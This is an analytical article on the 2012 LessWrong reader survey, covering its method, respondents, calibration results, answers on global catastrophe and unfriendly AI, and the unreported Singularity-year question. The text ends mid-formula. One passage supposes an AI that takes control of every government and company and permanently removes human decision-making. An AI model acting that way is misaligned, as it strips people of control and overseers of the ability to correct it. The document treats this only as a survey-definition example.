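# The 2012 LessWrong survey: what readers said about AI catastrophe and the date of the Singularity

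## How the survey was run and who answered it

The 2012 Less Wrong Census/Survey was an online questionnaire for readers of LessWrong, a group blog and forum on rationality that began in 2009. It drew 1,195 responses in November 2012. Most questions were about respondents' backgrounds, beliefs and habits, but a few were about the future of humanity. For one of these, respondents picked the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, which is the survey's definition of a "global catastrophe". Unfriendly AI was the choice of 160 respondents (13.5%) and came third, behind a bioengineered pandemic and environmental collapse.

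Unfriendly AI was the community's term for a very capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on AI risk were widely read on the site, as were the Sequences, a long series of his blog posts. The share of the Sequences a person had read was one of the survey's measures of involvement. Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, designed the questionnaire, ran it and reported the answers in *2012 Survey Results*. He also asked for the year of the Singularity, a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence and abruptly changes the world, but left those answers out of the results.

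For numerical questions, Yvain gave the mean, the median and the quartiles. When answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the median is the middle one, and the quartiles are the ones a quarter and three quarters of the way along. A few extreme answers can change the mean a lot but barely affect the median. For example, respondents gave a mean of $309 a year to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI risk, and to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills. The median and both quartiles were zero.

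### Procedure and counts

On 19 October 2012 Yvain posted a draft titled *2012 Less Wrong Census Survey* and invited readers to criticise it, propose extra questions and recommend a quick internet IQ test. The thread drew 481 comments and led to about twenty changes, by Yvain's count. Yvain was using Google Forms to collect the answers and the statistics package SPSS to analyse them, and rejected tick-all-that-apply questions because there was no way to separate the answers in SPSS. Yvain was also reluctant to reword questions from earlier surveys, because that would make it impossible to tell whether opinion had changed.

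One reader in the thread raised an objection that bears directly on the AI results. The draft used "X-risk", short for existential risk, to label any disaster that kills over 90% of people. But an existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and humanity might still recover after losing 90% of its people. The reader proposed "global catastrophic risk" instead, and Yvain used that heading in the final version.

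The survey opened in early November. Yvain expected the main section to take ten or fifteen minutes and put many optional questions after it. The invitation went to anyone who read the post, including lurkers (readers who had never posted or commented). By custom, people who commented that they had taken the survey got upvotes. Many skipped the optional questions. While 1,095 people gave a probability that humanity would avoid a global catastrophe, only about 450 reported a score on the personality test near the end.

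Yvain closed the form on 26 November, after 23 days. The 2011 survey had run for 33 days and collected 1,090 responses. Yvain had talked about keeping the new one open for "a month or so", and one reader complained afterwards that they had put it off for that reason. Closing early probably lost few responses, since only about five a day were arriving in the last week. Yvain estimated that ten more days would have brought the total to no more than about 1,250.

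The results post is dated 7 December 2012, but readers were commenting on it by the early hours of 30 November (UTC), so Yvain must have published it within four days of closing the survey.

The answers on sex sum to 1,185, not 1,195, because Yvain removed nine duplicate entries, where someone had pressed "submit" twice, and one record that had turned into unreadable symbols. Yvain then released the data publicly, leaving out 117 people who had asked for privacy or skipped the privacy question. The public file holds 1,067 people, one fewer than the subtraction gives. It lacks timestamps and is close to the raw data, without all of the cleaning behind the published figures, so results recomputed from it will probably differ slightly.

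### Who answered

The respondents were the people who saw the post and chose to fill in the form, so the figures are only a rough guide to LessWrong's readers as a whole.

The respondents were young, with a mean age of 27.8, a median of 26 and quartiles of 22 and 31. Men made up 89% and women 10%. About 55% lived in the United States, and the next largest groups were in the United Kingdom (8.7%) and Canada (6.2%). Some 40% were students. Practical computing was by far the most common profession, at 29%. Only 39 people, or 3.3%, worked in AI, so the survey's answers about AI came mostly from people outside the field.

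The lopsided sex ratio may have affected the answers about the future. Yvain found that beliefs about cryonics, radical life extension, catastrophic risk and whether we live in a simulation, among others, tended to go together. On life extension, men gave an average chance of 24.3% that someone now alive will reach the age of 1,000, while women gave 10.5%. Yvain reported that men also scored higher on the other beliefs in this cluster but did not publish those figures.

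Most respondents were not heavily involved in LessWrong. About 46% were lurkers, and three quarters of those had no account. Another 30% had commented but never written a post. Seven in ten had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and the median respondent spent ten minutes a day on the site. About a quarter (306 people) had read nearly all of the Sequences, but 99 had not known that the Sequences existed until they reached the question about them.

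Yvain doubted that the survey had reached the community's core either. Several people close to the community had not heard of it until Yvain told them in person, including one who spent her time in the LessWrong chat channel and another who mostly went to meetups. A reader replied that a link to the survey had been at the top of the chat channel the whole time. Vladimir Nesov, another user of the site, had found 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments each, but only about 600 of the survey's respondents had ever commented, so some 800 active or once-active commenters had either left or not taken part. Yvain concluded that the respondents were "only a small sample" of the people with a fair claim to belong to the community.

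Turnover was also high. Of those who said whether they had taken an earlier survey, 458 had and 559 had not. Yvain combined this with how long people had been on the site and estimated that the 1,200 or so respondents included 500 who had taken the 2011 survey, 400 who had been around in 2011 but skipped it, and 300 newcomers. About 75% of those who had posted in Main, the site's more prominent section, had taken the survey the year before, compared with about 25% of lurkers. A difference between the 2011 and 2012 averages could therefore reflect a change in who answered as plausibly as a change of mind.

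### The calibration test

Much of the survey's information about catastrophe comes from probabilities that respondents entered. Yvain also checked their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right. A well-calibrated person who is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers gets about seventy of them right.

Respondents had to guess the birth year of Thomas Bayes, the clergyman Bayesian statistics is named after, without looking it up. They then had to state how confident they were that their guess was within 20 years of the right answer. Yvain took 1701 as the true date and counted guesses from 1681 to 1721 as correct. The table compares Yvain's figures with a recount that a reader posted in the comments on *2012 Survey Results*.

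| Stated confidence | Correct, Yvain's count | Correct, reader's recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 10% of 30 | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| 5–15% | 14.8% of 183 | 25 of 183 (13.7%) |
| 15–25% | 10.3% of 242 | 21 of 226 (9.3%) |
| 25–35% | 10.7% of 225 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 35–45% | 11.2% of 98 | 10 of 90 (11.1%) |
| 45–55% | 17% of 118 | 19 of 110 (17.3%) |
| 55–65% | 20.1% of 62 | 11 of 53 (20.8%) |
| 65–75% | 26.4% of 34 | 7 of 31 (22.6%) |
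| 75–85% | 36.4% of 33 | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| 85–95% | 60.2% of 20 | 12 of 19 (63.2%) |
| 95–100% | 85.7% of 23 | 30 of 34 (88.2%) |

The reader noticed that the bands overlapped at their edges, that some people had entered fractions where Yvain wanted percentages, and that 60.2% of 20 people is not a whole number. Fixing these problems changed very little. People who were about 50% confident were right 17% of the time. In the recount, 168 of 998 answers across all bands were correct, or 16.8%, while mean stated confidence was 33.6%.

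Yvain called the results "atrocious" and hoped at first that lurkers were to blame. A second analysis took only people with at least two years in the community and at least 100 points of karma, the score that users earn from other users' votes. That left about 210 people, and they did no better. (Yvain withheld the exact figures because of some minor errors in them.)

In 2011, by contrast, respondents as a group were somewhat underconfident. Yvain's *2011 Survey Results* describes a similar question, which asked for the year Isaac Newton published the *Principia* (1687). Mean confidence was 34.3%, and 41.9% of people were right. Those who gave themselves better than even odds were very well calibrated, except for those who claimed certainty, of whom 28.6% were wrong. A second test in 2011, on whether a respondent's IQ would turn out to be above the survey's average, also showed underconfidence.

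The same forum is unlikely to have lost its judgement in a year, especially as some 500 people took both surveys. Yvain suspected that the question was at fault, because Bayesian statistics feels modern and people expect its founder to have lived later than he did. A commenter added that Bayes's essay came out after his death, when he would have been 62. Anyone who roughly knew the date of the essay and pictured its author in his thirties would have guessed a birth year about thirty years too late.

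Other commenters made the more basic complaint that one question cannot measure calibration at all. Nearly everyone will be overconfident on a question that is harder than it looks and underconfident on one that is easier than it looks, and these effects can cancel only across a pool of questions. In the extreme case, if a thousand people state the probability that one particular coin will land heads, everyone who says 50% will be right together or wrong together, which shows nothing about their calibration. Someone objected that the earlier surveys had also relied on a single date and had produced good results. The reply was that those dates had not been surprisingly early.

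The commenters seem to have been right. On ten calibration questions in a later edition of the survey, respondents expected to get 4.79 right on average and got 4.40, so they were slightly overconfident. The 2012 survey also included questions that CFAR had adapted from research on five cognitive biases or reasoning errors. On the four questions that allowed a comparison, respondents showed less bias than published studies usually find, though they still showed clear bias on two or three of them.

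The calibration results are a reason not to rely on the survey's exact probabilities, though the 17% hit rate among people who said 50% on the Bayes question doesn't justify cutting every probability by two thirds. In both years the hit rate was nearly flat across the lower half of the scale. In 2012, for example, people who said 10% did about as well as people who said 40%. Differences of that size between respondents were almost no help in telling who was right, even on questions of historical fact. Some people had even less to go on for the long-range questions. One respondent admitted turning gut feelings into numbers and supposed that plenty of others had too.

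A large number of respondents does not protect against an error that most of them share. In 2011 the mean guess for the year the *Principia* was published was exactly right, at 1687, and Yvain praised the wisdom of crowds. In 2012 the median guess for the year of Bayes's birth was 1780, 79 years too late, even though 1,105 people answered.

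## The questions on global catastrophe and unfriendly AI

Yvain asked respondents to give the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a global catastrophe and to pick the most likely cause of one. Yvain didn't ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the answers to these two questions aren't enough to calculate it reliably.

### What respondents answered

On average, the 1,095 people who answered the probability question gave humanity a 71.1% chance of avoiding a global catastrophe. The median was 80%, and the quartiles were 55% and 90%. The implied risk of catastrophe had a mean of 28.9% and a median of 20%, with quartiles of 10% and 45%. These figures cover all causes, including asteroids and AI.

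Respondents disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 10% or less and another quarter at 45% or more, and the most pessimistic pulled the mean well above the median. Typing errors may also have raised the mean slightly. Some people entered fractions instead of percentages on the calibration question. Anyone who did the same here, typing 0.8 for an 80% chance of survival, would be counted as almost certain of catastrophe unless Yvain caught the mistake. About 14 such errors would raise the mean risk by one percentage point but barely change the median, so the median of 20% is the safer figure to quote.

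The other question came with a list of disasters. *2012 Survey Results* gives these counts:

| Disaster most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100 | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 23% | 272 |
| Environmental collapse | 14.5% | 171 |
| Unfriendly AI | 13.5% | 160 |
| Nuclear war | 13.1% | 155 |
| Economic or political collapse | 11.6% | 137 |
| Natural pandemic | 8.4% | 99 |
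| Nanotechnology | 4.1% | 49 |
| Asteroid | 3.6% | 43 |

These add up to 1,086 people, about 100 fewer than took the survey. Some of the rest presumably skipped the question. Others wrote in an answer, such as "unknown unknowns".

Unfriendly AI came third only narrowly, with five more votes than nuclear war, and just 34 votes separated second place from fifth. The ranking also depends on how Yvain divided up the list. Pandemics had two entries, which together drew 371 votes (31%), more than twice as many as AI. Someone who gave an engineered pandemic a 6% chance, a natural one 4% and unfriendly AI 7% would have voted for AI, despite thinking some kind of pandemic was more likely. One reader would have preferred to answer "infrastructure disaster", which wasn't on the list but could have covered several of the listed options.

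### Why the answers give no probability of AI catastrophe

Multiplying the two results does not give a sound estimate of the risk from AI, because 13.5% is the share of people who ranked AI first, not AI's share of the danger. The product would be 2.7% using the median risk of 20%, or 3.9% using the mean risk.

A vote for AI meant only that the respondent thought it more likely than anything else on the list. That respondent might have thought AI would probably kill everyone, or might have put the total risk at 0.1%, with AI slightly ahead of the rest. One commenter recalled voting for economic or political collapse "with no very great certainty", and that vote counted as much as a confident one.

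In two hypothetical groups of 100 people, everyone puts the total risk of a global catastrophe at 20%, and 15 people in each group name AI as the most likely cause. In Group A, those 15 think AI accounts for nearly all of the risk, and the other 85 think it accounts for none. In Group B, everyone takes the risk from AI seriously, but 85 people think some other disaster is slightly more likely.

| | Chance of AI catastrophe, according to the 15 who name AI | According to the other 85 | Group mean |
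|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 19% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Group B | 11% | 9% | 9.3% |

Group B's mean is more than three times Group A's, yet both groups would have given Yvain the same answers on total risk and the same number of votes for AI. Multiplying would give 3% for both, which is about right for Group A and far too low for Group B.

The possible range is wider still. Suppose that exactly one of the eight listed disasters must be the cause. A person who sees a 20% total risk and ranks AI first must then give AI between 2.5%, an eighth of the total, and the full 20%. A person with the same total risk who ranks something else first can give AI anything from zero to just under 10%, because the other disaster has to be likelier. If 15 people rank AI first and 85 rank something else first, the mean probability for AI could be anywhere between about 0.4% and 11.5%.

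Yvain's public data file has both answers for each person, so an analyst could repeat this calculation with each respondent's own total instead of a flat 20%. The result would still be a range, probably a wide one, because a single figure would have required a direct question about AI.

### The 90% threshold

A reader of the draft had already objected that a disaster on this scale need not be an existential risk. A commenter on *2012 Survey Results* gave two examples. One catastrophe might kill 95% of people, after which humanity could recover and colonise the galaxy. Another might kill only 5% but permanently prevent people from settling beyond Earth, which would limit economic growth. The survey's definition includes the first catastrophe but not the second.

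Someone replied that the point doesn't matter if humanity was never going to settle space anyway. The answer was that thinkers like Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definition of existential risk the commenter was using, would regard anything that prevents settlement as a catastrophe in itself, even if life seems to go on as normal.

One respondent who chose engineered pandemics said they would have answered differently if the question had been about existential risks, but didn't say what they would have picked.

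The distinction matters less if a disaster that kills 90% of people would go on to kill everyone. One commenter thought it probably would. Another disagreed, pointing out that humanity had once dwindled to tens of thousands of people in scattered pockets and had survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano. Natural pandemics don't kill everyone they infect, and people's immune systems vary so much that some would probably survive even an engineered disease. Killing 99.99% of humanity would leave 700,000 people, which this commenter thought was more than enough to repopulate the planet. Others replied that genetic engineering might get around these defences and that surviving a disease doesn't always make people immune to it.

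If optimists are right that a pandemic would leave survivors, the survey's threshold favours pandemics over AI. A disease that killed 95% of people and then burned out would count just as much as an AI that kept killing until nobody was left, as it might if its goals required getting rid of people. A respondent could therefore consistently name a pandemic here and still think AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

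An AI could also take control of the world without killing many people. Suppose one ran every government and company, kept several billion people fed and healthy, and never again let them decide anything important. That would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost most of its potential. The term "unfriendly AI" covered threats to human welfare as well as survival, but the survey's questions were only about survival. A respondent who was certain of this outcome should therefore have given humanity a 100% chance of avoiding a global catastrophe, and had no reason to name AI as the most likely cause of mass death.

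The questions also stopped at 2100, so a person who expected a lethal AI in 2120 had to leave it out of both answers. These limits also excluded other disasters, such as a nuclear war that kills half of humanity or a political collapse that ends in a permanent worldwide dictatorship. But they mean that respondents could have worried a good deal about AI even if few voted for it.

### The dispute over the low share for AI

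Many readers had expected more respondents to name AI, given the prominence of Yudkowsky's essays on the site, or at least found its share worth arguing about. One reader of the 2012 results was surprised that almost a third of respondents had named a pandemic, and wondered whether the forum's discussions of existential risk were "somewhat misallocated".

Readers had a similar argument the year before, when 16.5% of respondents named unfriendly AI. One reader thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, given that 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. The reader suggested that the issue might be too hard for most people to grasp, that the Institute might have explained it badly, or that most respondents might be right that AI was not the biggest danger.

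The most direct reply was that respondents had been asked which disaster was most likely, and the most likely disaster need not be the most worrying. A respondent who thought unfriendly AI was half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times as bad would choose nuclear war, even though the expected loss from AI was 500 times as great. Someone else added that the Sequences had presented AI only as a serious risk, not as the most serious one.

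Another commenter thought that worry should also depend on what anyone can do about a risk. An altruist has little reason to worry about an inevitable disaster, or one that sensible, well-funded people are already working to prevent. A less harmful risk that hardly anyone is working on might deserve more attention. By this standard, a forum could reasonably spend more time on AI than on pandemics even if all its members thought pandemics were more likely. To justify that choice, it would need evidence about funding and the chances of success, which the survey didn't collect.

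Several people gave timing as their reason. Unfriendly AI depends on breakthroughs that are hard to predict, while an engineered pandemic already seemed possible in the near future. One reader saw a significant chance that nuclear or biological weapons would cause a catastrophe before AI could. Another thought that advanced AI of any kind was very unlikely before 2100, so it was an odd choice for the most likely catastrophe before then. AI research was still worth doing, because a hard problem needs an early start.

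There was also an argument that AI was worth working on even if it wasn't the main threat, because a friendly AI (one whose goals fit human welfare) might be the best protection against everything else. A sceptic asked how AI could be powerful enough to save humanity and yet not dangerous enough to be the leading risk. The reply was a hypothetical world with four features:

- Without advanced AI, other disasters will kill everyone in 2100.
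- If unfriendly AI comes first, it will kill everyone.
- If friendly AI comes first, and before 2100, it will save everyone.
- Friendly AI is no harder to build than the unfriendly kind.

In such a world, other disasters could be the more pressing threat, while friendly AI would be the only way to survive them. The sceptic accepted this. But it doesn't follow that everyone should work on AI. Another reader pointed out that if friendly AI is 50 years away and other disasters could well strike within 10 or 20, people have to deal with those disasters by other means or they will never get to build it.

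Two commenters discussed what the vote showed about the community's biases. One noted the irony that critics would probably have taken it as a sign of groupthink if 83.5% had named AI. The other had expected LessWrong readers to overrate the danger, because concern about AI was part of the reason the site existed. The result made this commenter less confident of that, but the commenter still thought readers were more likely to overestimate the danger than underestimate it, and so favored slightly lowering the probability of extinction by AI. That is a reasonable way to treat a biased source, but it requires an initial estimate of the danger. The share of first-place votes doesn't provide one, since it would have made Group A and Group B look equally alarmed.

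In a later thread, someone suggested that communities tend to think their favourite subject is the most important one, and that computer scientists would be the most likely to put AI first. Another reader checked the survey answers of people in computing, including those in AI. Of these, 14.4% named unfriendly AI, only slightly more than the 13.5% of all respondents who did, and 23.7% named an engineered pandemic, a subject the forum rarely discussed. Working with computers therefore seems to have made little difference. The 39 respondents who worked in AI could still have held quite different views, since they were too few to affect these percentages much.

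The reader who suspected a misallocation was right that the forum's interests didn't match its readers' votes. But the replies gave several reasons why both could be sensible, and the survey data can't show which of them applied.

### Ties to the community

People who were more involved in LessWrong more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. They also gave a higher overall risk of catastrophe and expected the Singularity sooner. These findings come from a reader's analysis in the comments on *2011 Survey Results*, which covered 822 respondents who had answered at least one of the probability questions and had used percentages. The reader measured involvement by putting respondents' karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences they had read on a common scale, then averaging the three.

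All three differences met the analyst's threshold for significance, meaning that they would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if there were no real link. For the Singularity, this was after the analyst had trimmed the most extreme years. The analyst's comment doesn't include the size of the differences, and with 822 people even a modest difference can meet the threshold. The finding about AI is the least rigorous of the three because, for questions with a list of options, the analyst tested whether the answers as a whole varied with involvement, then picked out the clearest differences by eye.

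One possible explanation is that the site's earliest members came from a different community. Many had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias, an older and rather libertarian blog, and the analyst found that length of membership accounted for a link between involvement and libertarian politics. But the links with AI, catastrophe and the Singularity all remained when the analyst left out length of membership and measured involvement only by karma and reading.

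The 2012 answers of the most active users fit the same pattern. A commenter on *2012 Survey Results* looked up everyone in the public file who claimed at least 4,000 karma. Ten of them named unfriendly AI, seven an engineered pandemic, three nanotechnology and two nuclear war, while one wrote "unknown unknowns" and one was unsure. None of them chose environmental collapse, economic or political collapse, a natural pandemic or an asteroid, which together drew 38% of all respondents. Their median estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe was 25%, compared with 20% overall. With only 24 answers, a few different votes would have changed the results noticeably, but AI's share was about three times its share in the survey as a whole.

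The link between involvement in LessWrong and concern about AI could have arisen in two ways. Reading the site may have persuaded people that AI was dangerous. But people who were already worried about AI also had more reason to read the Sequences and keep posting, and those who found the subject silly had more reason to leave. The analysis of the 2012 questions on cognitive bias included a similar warning that LessWrong might make people more rational or might attract people who already were.

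A reader of the 2011 results had suggested asking people which subjects they had changed their minds about after reading the Sequences. This would at least have separated respondents who remembered being persuaded from those who had agreed all along. But the reader admitted that a survey of LessWrong couldn't measure how persuasive the Sequences were, because it would miss people who had read them and not stayed.

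## The question on the year of the Singularity

Yvain asked respondents to name a year such that the Singularity was equally likely to come before or after it. People who doubted that it would ever happen could calculate this year in two ways, with results decades or even thousands of years apart. Yvain reworded the question for the 2012 survey to rule out one of these ways, but didn't report the answers.

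### Two readings of the earlier wording

Respondents to the 2009 and 2011 surveys could read the question as asking for either of two years. The conditional median is the year the Singularity is equally likely to come before or after, assuming it happens at all. The unconditional median is the year by which a person gives the Singularity a 50% chance of having happened, counting the possibility that it never happens.

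Suppose someone gives the Singularity a 60% chance of ever happening. If it does happen, they see a 50% chance that it comes by 2070 and an 83% chance that it comes by 2150. Their conditional median is therefore 2070. But the overall chance they give to a Singularity is only 30% by 2070 (60% of 50%) and doesn't reach about 50% until 2150 (60% of 83%), so their unconditional median is 2150.

The general rule is to divide 0.5 by the chance that the Singularity ever happens. Here 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, so the unconditional median is the year by which the Singularity has an 83% chance of having come, if it comes at all. The more a person doubts, the further out they have to go:

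| Chance that the Singularity ever happens | Chance of its having come by the unconditional median year, if it ever comes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 51% | 98% |
| Below 50% | No such year |

A commenter on the 2011 survey gave a more extreme example. It starts with a 0.03% chance of a Singularity in each of the next thousand years, which compounds to about 26%. The chance then halves with each further millennium, to 13%, 6.5% and so on, for a total of about 52%. Half of that total falls before 3011, so the conditional median is 3011, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until about AD 7000.

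That commenter had given a year conditional on the Singularity happening, but others had not. One person had counted the possibility of no Singularity, while admitting that the first part of the question, taken literally, suggested leaving it out. Another had added up the probabilities for each year until they reached 50%, which gave a much later year than assuming the Singularity would happen. The 2011 answers therefore mixed conditional and unconditional years.

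Taking the median of such a mixture doesn't fix the problem. Even if every respondent held the same 60% view from the first example, the survey's median would be 2070 or 2150 depending on which reading most of them chose.

Blank answers were also hard to interpret. According to one reader, the 2011 form had a warning that a blank would count as a belief that the Singularity would never happen. Someone else thought a blank was for anyone who gave it less than a 50% chance of happening, which is a much weaker view. People also skip questions for other reasons, such as having no opinion or being in a hurry. The warning also drew guesses from people who would rather have skipped the question, including the reader who described it.

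### The 2012 revision

A reader of the October 2012 draft raised both problems and suggested a new wording. Respondents would give the year by which the Singularity had a 50% chance of happening. The other 50% would cover both a later Singularity and none at all. Anyone who thought it would probably never happen would write "never".

Letting respondents write "never" would have separated disbelief from a skipped question. It would also have kept the sceptics in the calculation, because Yvain could have put every "never" at the end of the ordered list. If 300 of 1,000 respondents had written "never", the median would have been roughly the 500th-earliest answer. The whole group would have had a median year as long as fewer than half wrote "never".

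Yvain promised to fix the question but chose the other reading. According to a commenter in January 2013, the final version was explicitly conditional. The commenter expressed it as an equation:

P(before the year | Singularity ever) = P(after the year | Singularity ever) = 0.5

The vertical bar means "given that". A respondent's comment from November 2012 supports this account. The respondent thanked Yvain for the change on behalf of people who gave the Singularity anything from a tiny chance to slightly over 50%. These people gain most from a conditional question, because an unconditional one leaves them with no year to give or a very remote one.

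Even a firm sceptic could answer the new version, and nobody had to name a year like AD 7000 just because they were unsure. But the answers didn't show how likely people thought the Singularity was. Someone who gave it a 2% chance, but would expect it around 2070 if it came at all, could give the same answer as someone who was certain it would happen. The published results include no estimates of the chance that the Singularity will ever happen. With such estimates, an analyst could have worked out, for example, that someone who answered 60% and 2070 saw a 30% chance of a Singularity by 2070.

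The change also made it harder to compare 2012 with earlier years, which was Yvain's usual reason for leaving old questions alone. A doubter's median year is normally earlier when they assume the Singularity will happen, so the new wording could make it seem closer even if nobody had changed their mind. But the new wording also brought in answers from sceptics who would previously have left the question blank, and their years may have been later than average. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

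### Which event respondents were dating

The revision dealt with doubt about whether the Singularity would happen, but respondents still had to decide what would count as one. One complained about this in November 2012 and settled on a weak version of science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's "event horizon" idea. On this view, the Singularity is the point beyond which people can't foresee the future, because minds smarter than theirs are shaping it.

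A reader of the draft had already called the Singularity tricky to define and asked for an extra question on when someone would first build a human-level AI, if ever. Yvain apparently didn't add one, since the 2012 results contain no such question. A year later, in *2013 Census/Survey* (2013), Yvain invited suggestions for the next survey and linked to a draft that was still the same as the 2012 form. One reader thought its Singularity question was ill-defined and proposed asking about a more specific event instead, such as strong AI or a sudden intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent.

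Which event a respondent counted as the Singularity could easily change their answer by decades. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2045 and AI that far surpassed humans in 2065 could give either year.

Another reader of the 2013 draft noticed that the question seemed to assume the Singularity hadn't happened yet. Whether it has happened also depends on the definition. Someone replied that respondents should use the standard definition used throughout the site. That would work for regular readers, but some respondents had not heard of the Sequences.

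### The unreported answers

The 2012 results post has no mean, median or quartiles for the year of the Singularity, and Yvain didn't explain why. Yvain did mention being exhausted by the end of the analysis and left further work to readers.

In January 2013 a reader looked for the community's 50% date. Another gave the figures for 2009 and 2011, noted that Yvain had never reported the answers for 2012, and suggested using the raw data. A commenter then analyzed the data after removing entries such as 2147483647, 30 and 1800. Text copies of the thread include the remark about these entries but not the results, so they give no median or quartiles for 2012. Anyone with the public data file can still calculate them. The median from another year would be a poor substitute because the question's wording changed.

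The three entries may not all have been jokes. The first is the largest number that fits in a standard 32-bit signed integer, so a programmer might type it to mean "as late as possible" or "never". The second could mean 2030 or "in 30 years". The third might come from someone who thinks the Industrial Revolution was the Singularity. Removing them was still reasonable, since none is a usable forecast as it stands, and it would make little difference to a median based on hundreds of answers.

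Among 1,000 answers, a single entry of 2147483647 would raise the mean by more than two million years.

The best-known case is the 2009 survey, where the mean answer was AD 9,899. The published explanation was that one person had insisted on AD 100,000. An outlier can raise a mean this way, but one answer of 100,000 doesn't fully explain the figure. With everyone else answering around 2070, it would produce a mean of 9,899 only if about a dozen people had answered. Yvain put the growth in responses from 2009 to 2011 at 650%, which implies that roughly 150 people took the first survey. With that many answers, an entry of 100,000 would raise the mean to only about AD 2,700. There must have been other very late answers, or the entry was really about a million.

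Some very late years were probably sincere, at least before 2012. A commenter on the 2011 survey pointed out that someone who gave the Singularity a 50.01% chance of ever happening, and did not take the question to assume it would happen, would have to give an extremely distant year. For this reason, the commenter hoped Yvain would report more than the mean. Yvain did, and called the 2011 mean "useless".

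Outliers can also create false correlations. In the comments on the 2012 results, a reader reported that taller people guessed lower heights for the world's tallest redwood, with a correlation of −0.23. The person who had analysed CFAR's questions found almost the same correlation in the uncleaned data and traced it to one respondent, who claimed to be 13 cm tall and guessed 10,000 feet for the tree. In the cleaned data the correlation was −0.02. Anyone testing whether some group expects the Singularity sooner should therefore deal with the extreme years first.

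### Whether the year 2100 influenced the answers

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. This was a concern in the 2011 survey, which asked about catastrophes before 2100 and then asked for the year of the Singularity. One reader warned of the problem and suggested swapping the questions. Another read the warning just before taking the survey and was confident of being immune, but then couldn't stop thinking about 2100, even after trying 2090, 2110 and 1776 instead.

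Yvain made the swap after 104 people had responded, and compared their answers with the later ones. *2011 Survey Results* reports that a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, found no significant difference. The observed difference was in the opposite direction from the one anchoring would predict.

The t-test result is weak evidence that anchoring had no effect, because a t-test compares means and a few extreme years make the mean of these answers very unstable. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1,000 years, the means for the first 104 respondents and the later ones (986 at most) would have had to differ by about 200 years to be significantly different. A single answer of AD 35,000 would make the standard deviation that large. Since the median answer was 2080, a pull towards 2100 would have moved the typical answer by a couple of decades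 at most. The test could have detected a shift of that size only if Yvain had first removed the extreme years.

The two groups may also have been different kinds of people, since Yvain didn't assign respondents to them at random. The first 104 respondents were probably more involved in LessWrong than those who came later, and more involved respondents tended to expect the Singularity sooner. If seeing 2100 made the first group's answers later, that tendency could have cancelled out the effect.

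The problem seems to have returned in 2012. After taking the survey, one respondent warned of possible anchoring because the question on global catastrophe, which mentioned 2100, came right before the one on the Singularity. Yvain had abandoned that order in 2011. The respondent wrote the warning in a simple cipher so that people who hadn't yet taken the survey wouldn't read it by accident.

A cluster of answers at 2100 in the 2012 data wouldn't prove anchoring, because people also like round numbers. To find out, Yvain would have had to ask a random half of the respondents the Singularity question first.

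## How the answers compare with other editions and with expert polls

LessWrong readers also answered similar questions in 2009, 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016, and their answers changed little. The median chance they gave of avoiding a global catastrophe before 2100 was 80% every time, and every published median for the year of the Singularity fell between 2067 and 2090. In polls that began in the same month as the 2012 survey, AI experts and conference-goers gave a median of 2040, but they were asked about an event that could come decades before a Singularity.

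### Results by year

| Edition | Respondents | Singularity year: median (quartiles) | Chance of no global catastrophe: mean; median (quartiles) | Named unfriendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 (quartiles not reported) | 73.1%; 80% (quartiles not reported) | Asked, not reported |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 (2050, 2150) | 67.6%; 80% (50%, 90%) | 180 (16.5%) |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Reworded, not reported | 71.1%; 80% (55%, 90%) | 160 (13.5%) |
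| 2013 | 1,636 | 2089 (2060, 2150) | 72.9%; 80% (60%, 95%) | 233 (14.2%) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 (2060, 2150) | 72.1%; 80% (55%, 90%) | 244 (16.2%) |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 2080 (quartiles not reported) | 76.3%; 80% (quartiles not reported) | 271 (17.2% of those who answered) |

The 2009 survey must have included a question about the greatest risk, because a commenter on *Survey Results* (2009) was puzzled by someone who had chosen an asteroid strike but gave humanity only a 70% chance of surviving the century. Yvain didn't publish the share of respondents who chose each risk.

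The mean chance of avoiding a catastrophe was lowest in 2011, but typing errors may explain much of the gap. In *2011 Survey Results*, Yvain admitted not knowing whether people who entered ".01" meant 1% or 0.01%. If 48 people typed fractions such as 0.8 instead of percentages, that would account for the whole difference between 2011 and 2012. That many is plausible, since 108 of the 930 people in the 2011 public file had either used decimals or skipped every probability question.

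The 2013 and 2014 results posts list these answers under "P(Global catastrophic risk)", although the question asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The label seems to have misled the people who analysed the data. In *2014 Survey Results*, they found it weird that belief in catastrophic risk went with disagreement with the Sequences. For example, the answers had a correlation of −0.17 with support for the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of the Singularity Institute. But a low number on this question means a high risk, so MIRI's supporters saw slightly more danger than other people. This fits the 2011 finding that more involved readers gave a higher risk of catastrophe.

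A respondent to a later edition noticed the same heading above the question and warned that anyone skimming could easily answer the opposite question.

### The fall in AI's share of the vote

Unfriendly AI's share fell by 3.0 percentage points between 2011 and 2012. If the two surveys were independent random samples from groups with identical views, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap that arises by chance) would be

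√(0.149 × 0.851 × (1/1,090 + 1/1,185)) ≈ 0.015

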